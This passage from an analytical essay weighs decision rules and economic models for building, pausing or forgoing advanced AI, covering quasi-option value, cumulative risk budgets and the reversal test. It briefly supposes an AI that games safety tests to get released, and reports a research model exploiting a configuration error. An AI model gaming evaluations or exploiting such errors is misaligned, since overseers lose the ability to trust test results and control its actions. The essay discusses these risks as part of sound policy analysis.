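As before, maximin picks Build if only Forgo could turn out worse than extinction. If both could lead to −80, they tie under maximin, and leximin picks Forgo because its next-worst outcome is 50, compared with 0 for Build. Minimax regret picks Build in both cases. Forgo's largest regret is 180, which occurs if it leads to the tyranny when AI would have succeeded. Build's largest regret is 50 if only Forgo could lead to −80, and 130 if both could. Minimax regret picks Forgo only if Build's worst outcome is below −130.

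There are two reasons to think that the worst futures with AI are worse than the worst futures without it. The first is that they could be much larger. By Bostrom's figures, quoted earlier, the accessible universe could support 10^16 times as many years of life as Earth could. If suffering adds up in the way he assumes happiness does, a miserable future spread across the galaxies would be far worse than one confined to a single planet. Reaching other galaxies would probably require advanced AI.

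The other reason is how long a tyranny could last. A tyranny that enforced a ban on advanced AI would still depend on human soldiers and officials, who can change sides, tire of their work or die. Narrower AI could help it watch people, but it would have no servants programmed to obey every order, so its victims' grandchildren would have some chance of getting rid of it.

So it is hard to defend a table in which Forgo can lead to something worse than extinction but Build cannot. If the terrible futures on both sides are credible enough to list, Build's worst outcome is probably worse than Forgo's, and maximin favours Forgo as long as the ban holds. If the ban could fail, as pauses can, Forgo could also lead to the terrible futures that AI could cause, and maximin gives a tie.

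## Does irreversibility favour delay?

Probably the most common argument for a pause is that people who wait can still build advanced AI later, whereas extinction is permanent. The argument doesn't depend on a cautious decision rule, so it can also persuade someone who maximises expected utility. But it supports Pause rather than Forgo, because giving up AI for good also removes the chance to decide later.

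### Waiting in order to learn

Economists developed the argument in the 1970s to decide whether to build on wild land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher compared developing a natural area now with preserving it and deciding later, when people would know more about the value of each use. Development is permanent, so it rules out the later decision. Arrow and Fisher showed that planners should reduce their estimate of the benefits of developing now to account for losing that option, even if they are not averse to risk. Claude Henry found in the same year that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible investments too readily.

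Arrow and Fisher called the correction quasi-option value. In 1989, Michael Hanemann clarified that it is the value of future information to someone who has already decided to wait.

The example below uses the worked table's illustrative scores but leaves out Decline. In it, AI has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. If AI is safe, waiting lowers the score by 5 points because the benefits arrive later.

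| Plan | AI is safe (80%) | AI is unsafe (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 95 | 0 | 76 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 95 | 50 | 86 |
| Forgo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The quasi-option value is 10, the difference between waiting with learning (86) and waiting without it (76). Delay itself lowers the average by 4 points, so waiting with learning beats building now by 6. These are all ordinary averages, with no extra weight on bad outcomes. If people learn nothing while they wait, building now is better by those 4 points, even though extinction is just as permanent.

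The 10 points come from multiplying the 20 per cent chance of discovering the danger by the 50 points that people keep by giving up AI. If the world without AI scored only 5, the same discovery would add just 1 point, and waiting would score 77, against 80 for building now. A warning is therefore worth little when the alternative to AI is poor. If the warning helped researchers eventually turn an unsafe AI into a safe one worth 80, the quasi-option value would rise to 16.

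Whether waiting is better also depends on p, the probability that AI is unsafe. Waiting is better when 50p is greater than 5(1 − p), that is, when p is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent. Below that, even a perfect test isn't worth the delay. If waiting lost 1 point instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. Someone who values a future of millions of years would consider the loss from a short delay far smaller still.

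### What can go wrong during the wait

The example assumes that the test is perfect, that nothing else happens in the meantime, and that people act on the result. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Problem | Value of waiting | Building now is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Another disaster destroys everything first, with probability b | 86(1 − b) | b is above 7% |
| A less careful rival builds first, with probability r (worth 60) | 86 − 26r | r is above 23% |
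| Tests catch only a proportion k of unsafe systems | 76 + 10k | k is below 40% |
| AI is safe but people never resume, with probability z | 86 − 36z | z is above 17% |

The first row assumes that building AI now would prevent the other disaster. At the yearly rate implied by Ord's estimates for risks other than AI, the chance of such a disaster would take about a century to reach 7 per cent, so a pause of a few years is well within the limit. A rival is a more serious problem when leads are only a few months long. The limit of 23 per cent also depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's AI were worth 40, the limit would fall to 13 per cent.

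The last row covers two failures. Tests might wrongly classify a safe system as unsafe, or a pause might become a permanent ban, as some past moratoriums did.

### Learning from time, or from use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the economics of irreversibility to AI. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but might turn out to be harmful. Their planner is risk-neutral and initially puts the probability of an eventual disaster at 20 per cent. They get this figure by doubling the 10 per cent median for existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch back, and they go on suffering damage worth one to five times their output.

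Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the probability that one is coming. On these figures, it falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The planner therefore adopts the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage, and speeds up later.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in a new technology can delay its full adoption. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 per cent and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8 per cent. This is partly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so the possible losses grow faster too. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the total benefit lies far in the future. Their formula implies that the first sectors should nevertheless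 switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years rather than 18. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

In this model, private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a rule that lets low-risk sectors choose freely but makes the most dangerous ones wait until the technology looks safe.

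The slow timetable depends on the explicit assumption that the planner learns at the same rate whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and tries the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only when people use AI, and more reliably when more people use it.

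Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and may do damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 25 per cent. If people can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, the payoffs in Gans's model favour full adoption up to about 39 per cent, because using AI in the first period provides information for the second. (The formula in his 2024 manuscript has a sign error, which would make it 61 per cent.)

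If people can't withdraw AI once they have adopted it, the same payoffs again favour caution. At a 25 per cent chance of damage, the best choice is to adopt AI in half the economy in the first period, which gives an even chance of noticing any harm and leaves the other half unexposed.

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is convincing for harms like these. It fails for a system that would kill everyone, because nobody would survive to use the information. It could still apply to weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and study. OpenAI's September pause, for example, began after a research model exploited a configuration error that the company might not have found without running the model. But it is hard to know in advance which systems are weak enough to learn from in this way.

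### Models without learning

Irreversibility alone gives no reason to wait if waiting brings no new information. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner knows the risk and only has to decide how long to use the AI before shutting it down.

Using the AI for one more year makes people richer but might kill them, so whether to continue depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 for an average American today, and it rises as people get richer. The planner should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 if growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent. Below, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

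| γ | Best period of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, growth divided by risk is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The planner in this model uses AI immediately or not at all, because waiting would not reveal anything or make the AI safer.

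An online post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024), extends a model of growth and existential risk to include pauses that make AI safer. It also assumes the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, which makes AI less attractive. In one case, this cuts the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

Houlden first considers a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk. He assumes the pause cuts that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. Most of his cases favour no pause, because half a year of very fast growth outweighs such a small cut in risk. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the planner cares a lot about the future or the pause brings the larger cut in risk. In the best case, though, the pause raises the value of the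 future by 3.27 per cent, much more than the losses of around 0.4 per cent that Houlden describes.

He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6 and 0.27 per cent, but in many other cases no pause was worthwhile. In August 2025, Houlden announced that an error in the code had led it to select choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. He left the old table in place and linked to corrected code. With that code, some pause is best in cases he names. The original conclusion that a pause is worthwhile only under quite special conditions is therefore unreliable. He doesn't mention the six-month results in his correction.

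These pauses reduce a known risk, so they have no quasi-option value. Houlden suggests that uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous would be a further reason to pause, but leaves that for later work.

### Letting test results decide

Most of Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence similarly assume a known risk that falls over time, but one model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds learning. When the system first exists, the chance that launching it would be catastrophic is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers then make the system safer, and they test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk, so one with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time.

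Before any test, the average risk is 50 per cent. If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass lowers it to about 20 per cent and one failure raises it to about 80. A second pass lowers it to 12 per cent and a third to 9. The tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at separating fairly safe systems from moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass three tests in a row about half the time.

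In this model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and continue working on it if it keeps failing, so the launch date isn't fixed in advance. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the expected delay is short, typically no more than a year or two unless the system was very risky to begin with. Testing improves the expected result by a small percentage, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by making the launch safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attributes the small gain partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

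The assumption that riskier systems fail more often is also optimistic. A system that understood the tests and wanted to be released might pass more often the more dangerous it was, so repeated passes would not be reassuring. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. They may not be after spending heavily on the system.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and testing it in a restricted setting, then use the results to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing expected harm would work less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot observe what developers really expect.

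Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the real system exists, which weakens the case for pausing before then. If he is right, an early pause may teach people very little, and its value in the two-period example is closer to 76 than to 86. His plan to build first and pause before release avoids this problem, but an unsafe system that escapes during testing does as much harm as one that the tests miss. For this plan to beat an immediate launch in the example, researchers would have to detect and contain the danger in at least 40 per cent of the cases where it exists.

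### Waiting is irreversible too

Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it is hard to say which losses count as irreversible. Time runs in one direction, so in a sense every decision is irreversible, even one to spend the morning playing tennis. Every death is irreversible as well. He distinguishes the economists' sense of irreversibility, the loss of future options, from a second sense, in which a loss is so serious or distinctive that nothing could make up for it. Extinction is irreversible in both senses. Losing half a year of economic growth is irreversible only in the trivial sense that the half-year will never come back.

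People who die during a delay are the hard case, since advanced AI might have saved some of them. Their deaths are a permanent loss of the most serious kind, but they do not remove humanity's option to build AI later. In the two-period example, they should be counted in the 5 points lost by waiting. At today's death rate, 5 per cent of the people now alive would die in about six and a half years.

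How much this matters depends on what one values. For somebody who cares only about how long present people live, a world without AI scores about 3 instead of 50, on Bostrom's life expectancy figures. Learning that AI is unsafe then helps very little, so even with a perfect test, waiting is worth 76.6, compared with 80 for building now. Such a person should accept a delay of just under a year at most, which fits the short pauses Bostrom recommends.

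Environmental economists have studied a similar problem, with permanent losses on both sides. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which seems to favour cutting emissions early. But money spent on a wind farm or a cleaner factory cannot be recovered if climate change turns out to be mild. Charles Kolstad modelled both effects in the 1990s and found that the sunk investment could matter more. People who have emitted too much can emit less later, so the gas's long life limits them only if they would eventually want emissions below zero. The prospect of learning more could therefore be a reason to spend somewhat less on cutting emissions now.

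Kolstad's result does not carry over directly to AI, because nobody can compensate for extinction by being more careful afterwards. But his method of asking which mistakes people could later correct is useful. If a pause proves unnecessary, people can resume development and recover most of the benefits, though not the lives lost in the meantime. A pause that becomes a ban nobody can lift, however, should be counted with the other permanent mistakes.

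Building also becomes harder to reverse long before any catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they harm learning. Companies that have bought chips and reorganised their work around AI would resist stopping, and governments that relied on it for defence would resist even more. Giving up AI could therefore become harder the longer building continues, which is a reason to investigate early.

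### When waiting pays

The limits in the earlier table apply only when one thing goes wrong at a time, but a real pause might face several problems at once. Suppose tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems, and there is a 5 per cent chance that people never resume development even though AI is safe, a 1 per cent chance of another disaster, and a 10 per cent chance that a careless rival builds first. Each figure is well within its own limit, but together they reduce the value of waiting from 86 to 79.2, slightly less than the 80 from building now. All these numbers are illustrative.

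A shorter pause could restore the advantage of waiting. If waiting subtracted 1 point instead of 5 and the tests were just as good, waiting would be worth about 82. A shorter pause would also leave less time for rivals to advance or for other disasters to happen.

Waiting is also clearly better if AI is more dangerous than the example assumes. If the chance that AI is unsafe is 40 per cent, building now is worth 60, while waiting is worth about 68 even with all four problems and the rival's AI worth only 45. If the chance is 10 per cent and the rival's AI is worth 67.5, building now is worth 90 and waiting about 85. Whether a pause is a good idea can therefore depend on people's initial estimate of the danger, although one purpose of the pause is to improve that estimate.

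## What else in the framing changes the verdict?

The pause example treated building AI as one decision with one chance of disaster. In practice, developers train one model after another, and somebody has to approve each one. Suppose every training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. A government might accept that risk for a single run if the benefit were large. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty runs causes extinction is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 per cent. These numbers, and all the scores and risk limits in the examples below, are illustrative.

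### One training run or fifty

A chooser can approve every one of those runs and still reject the series under the same rule. This can happen if the chooser follows maximin but ignores any state with a probability below 2 per cent, to exclude far-fetched disasters. For a single run, extinction falls below the cut-off, so Build's worst outcome is 100 and Forgo's is 10, and the chooser picks Build. The same reasoning applies to each of the fifty runs. For the series as a whole, extinction is likely enough to count, so Build's worst outcome is 0 and the chooser picks Forgo. Without the cut-off, a chooser following maximin would have rejected the first run too.

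A limit on the risk of each run has the same weakness. A limit of 0.5 per cent would forbid all fifty runs. But if developers divided each run into ten steps with a 0.1 per cent risk each, it would permit all 500 steps, which together carry a 39.4 per cent risk.

The AI researcher David Krueger makes a similar complaint in a blog post, *marginal risk is bs*. Marginal risk is the danger that one system adds to the existing danger. Krueger argues that developers can make any increase look acceptable by reaching it in small steps, and that ten companies adding 1 per cent each in a month together add 10 per cent. A commenter on the post imagined three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence and only a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe by then. The chance of doom is 89 per cent with three developers and 86 per cent with two, so the third adds less than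 three percentage points. That increase is the relevant figure for a company that can only decide for itself, but a government that could stop all three should look at the 89 per cent.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model becomes the baseline for the next, every comparison can show a small increase while total risk keeps rising. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

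Expected utility handles a series of runs better, provided the chooser counts the benefits correctly. Suppose a world without advanced AI scores 70, and people reach 100 only after all fifty runs. The programme's expected score is 60.5, which is below 70, so they should not start. A company that credited the full 100 to each run would count the same benefit fifty times. It would value every run at 99 and approve it.

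A correct calculation can favour finishing a programme that people should never have begun. After 15 successful runs, the remaining 35 have a 70.3 per cent chance of going well, so continuing is slightly better than stopping, which is valued at 70. Approving a few early runs can therefore commit people to much more risk than is apparent.

The 39.5 per cent figure depends on the runs being independent, but Krueger accepts that they are not, because developers all use similar technology. If the danger came entirely from one shared flaw, which made either every run fatal or none, fifty runs would be no more dangerous than one. The runs are probably somewhere between these two extremes. The figure also depends on people completing all fifty runs whatever they learn along the way, so a plan with good stopping rules would be safer.

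### A budget for the whole programme

A cumulative risk budget limits the total risk of a whole series of runs, and the risk of each run counts against it. With a budget of 5 per cent, developers could do five runs at 1 per cent each, for a total of 4.9 per cent, but not a sixth. Fifty runs would fit only if each carried a risk of about 0.1 per cent. Dividing a run into smaller steps would no longer help, because together the steps would use as much of the budget as the undivided run.

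Other industries limit risk per unit of exposure, which at least lets people calculate the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard that allows at most one failure preventing safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These trigger safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things, but they do not specify how likely harm is.

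Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget for a single AI system in use, divided among its data, hardware and models. A budget for frontier development would be harder to manage, because all developers would have to share it. It would also reward companies for underestimating risk, since a lower estimate would allow them more training runs.

A budget might also miss dangers that no single run causes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how small disruptions from AI could gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. The same budget also has to apply to Forgo, where a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would use up nearly all of a 5 per cent budget in fifty years.

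### Which option is the default?

Maximin, minimax regret and expected utility give the same verdict whichever option people regard as normal. Some precautionary principles don't, because they put the burden of proof on one side. Sunstein notes that the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, from a meeting of environmentalists, puts that burden on the proponent of any activity that threatens harm.

It is not obvious who the proponent is, because developers want to build something new, but a ban would need a new enforcement system, which could also do harm. Suppose anyone who wants a change must show that its chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. The evidence allows a chance of extinction under Build of up to 50 per cent and a chance of decline under Forgo of up to 20 per cent. Neither developers nor supporters of a ban can meet the standard, so the outcome depends on the default. Development has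 to stop if the default is a world without advanced AI, and it continues if the default is continued development.

People often prefer an option just because it is the existing one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. About 60 per cent of the group with reliable service chose to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 per cent chose to keep their service and 6 per cent chose the more reliable one.

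Their **reversal test** is a way to detect this bias. If people think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse overall, and that changing it in the opposite direction would too, they should explain why its present value can't be improved. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias, because most possible values of a quantity could be improved by a small change in one direction or the other.

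Bostrom and Ord applied the test to genetic enhancement of intelligence, but it also works for the pace of AI development. Someone who opposes both slowing down and speeding up has to explain why the present pace is about right. Investment, chip supply and competition between companies largely determine that pace, and they would have produced the best balance of benefit and danger only by a remarkable coincidence. The test is no objection to wanting a slower or a faster pace.

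Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend the status quo:

- Evolution may already have found the best value. The nearest equivalent for AI is market competition, but a pace that helps companies win customers need not be good for everyone else.
- The change itself may cost too much. A slowdown might leave data centres idle and require inspectors, so this is a reasonable defence against small changes with small benefits.
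- The change may be risky. They reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. This defence is weaker than usual for AI, because keeping the pace constant still changes the world quickly.
- Perhaps only people who will exist anyway matter. That affects which pace is best, but it gives no reason to think the present one is.

The status quo is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the present value of a quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. A pause preserves today's level of AI, while continued development preserves today's rate of progress. Bostrom and Ord's **double reversal test** uses this ambiguity. Suppose a new algorithm is about to double the pace of AI development, and governments introduce safety rules that keep the pace where it was. Years later the algorithm's advantage runs out, and the rules hold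 development to half its old pace. Anyone who would introduce the rules and then keep them has a strong reason to want such rules today, even without the new algorithm. A similar scenario with a chip shortage and a subsidy would test the case for faster development.

Neither test helps much in deciding whether to give up AI altogether. Bostrom and Ord accept that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the burden of proof can be met in another way and that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think. The test also concerns only consequences, whereas Häggström's demand for public consent rests on a moral reason, which may be right or wrong but is not status quo bias.

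### How finely to grade catastrophes

Maximin's verdict can depend on whether all existential catastrophes get the same score. If permanent stagnation scores 0, as extinction does, and Forgo could lead to it, Build and Forgo tie.

Suppose extinction scores 0, permanent stagnation 1 and a collapse from which people recover 30. Maximin picks Forgo because its worst outcome is one point better, although Forgo gives up 50 points in Safe and 99 in Decline. For someone who scored stagnation at −1, maximin would pick Build. With a 20 per cent chance of Decline, raising that score from −1 to 1 would add only 0.4 points to Forgo's expected utility.

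A chooser could treat small differences as ties, but then the result depends on what counts as small. If differences of up to 3 points count as ties, the worst outcomes are tied again and leximin selects Build. If only differences of up to half a point count as ties, leximin selects Forgo.

People can also disagree about what the scores should measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the permanent loss of civilisation's capacities and the permanent loss of human agency. It also distinguishes a catastrophe's immediate severity from its effect on humanity's future. The next table scores three outcomes on both measures.

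| Outcome | Harm to people alive now | Effect on the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse, then recovery | 5 | 70 |
| Permanent loss of human agency | 40 | 2 |

Suppose somebody thinks that AI might permanently take control from people but would not kill them, and that the worst danger without AI is a collapse followed by recovery. Maximin selects Build on the first scale, where the worst outcomes score 40 for Build and 5 for Forgo, and Forgo on the second, where they score 2 for Build and 70 for Forgo.

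### How much precaution is enough?

Even people who agree on the default and the scores may not know when to stop taking precautions. Munthe (2019) observes in *The Black Hole Challenge* that people usually stop gathering evidence once making a decision matters more than further certainty. But if the possible harm is the end of humanity, nothing seems to matter more than making sure. Each existential risk could then absorb all available time and money, like a black hole.

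Maximin has this problem in an extreme form. Suppose a world without AI could score 12 in every state by spending nearly everything it produced on preventing decline. Maximin would rank this option above Forgo because its worst score is 12 rather than 10, even though it scores 38 points lower in both Safe and Unsafe.

Munthe compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of eternal torment is enough reason to attend mass. Häggström replies that the probabilities behind existential risks have better support than those behind religious doctrines, and that he and others ask only for a moderate amount of study. Munthe answers that any minimum standard for probability or evidence needs its own justification, and that asking for only moderate study does too if the stakes are as high as Häggström and others say. This is a fair challenge, but Munthe also has to justify a limit.

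He suggests two possible limits on what he calls the price of precaution. For a pause in AI development, this price would include the direct cost of safety research, the indirect risks from enforcement, and the loss from delayed benefits.

The first depends on finding a "good enough" option. The options range from using a technology immediately to never using it, with increasing investigation in between. If one is good enough, options with less investigation are irresponsible and those with more are much harder to justify. Munthe thinks the standard has to be absolute. If it were a compromise between the stakes in each case, the threat of extinction would always favour devoting everything to precaution. In his example, if everyone already lived to 300, hardly any extra risk would be worth taking to reach 400 or 500. But he admits that nobody has worked out what the standard should be.

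The second limit is practical. People are reluctant to start ambitious projects that have no end, and to stop them once they have started. Munthe therefore recommends setting end-points and exit-points in advance. These points can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. He finds this approach slightly more promising than the first.

An exit-point for an AI pause would also have to specify what happens if the danger is still unclear. "Resume after five years" and "give up after five years" both limit how long the investigation can last, but the first defaults to Build and the second to Forgo.

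### What to ask for

Companies' safety policies leave many of these choices unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no provider expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. xAI set a numerical threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but did not specify a tolerance for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often give no criteria for judging all their risks together.

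Anyone who cites a worst-case rule for or against building AI should disclose:

- who is choosing, and what they assume other developers will do
- the options and states on the list, and any probability below which they left a state out
- the number of training runs or years covered, and the total risk over that period
- the baseline for any marginal risk, and who has to prove what
- the scores of the worst outcomes, whose interests those scores reflect, and how small a difference counts as a tie
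- the highest price they would pay for precaution, and what happens when they reach it.

They should also give the smallest change that would alter the verdict, such as a lower score for a declining world.
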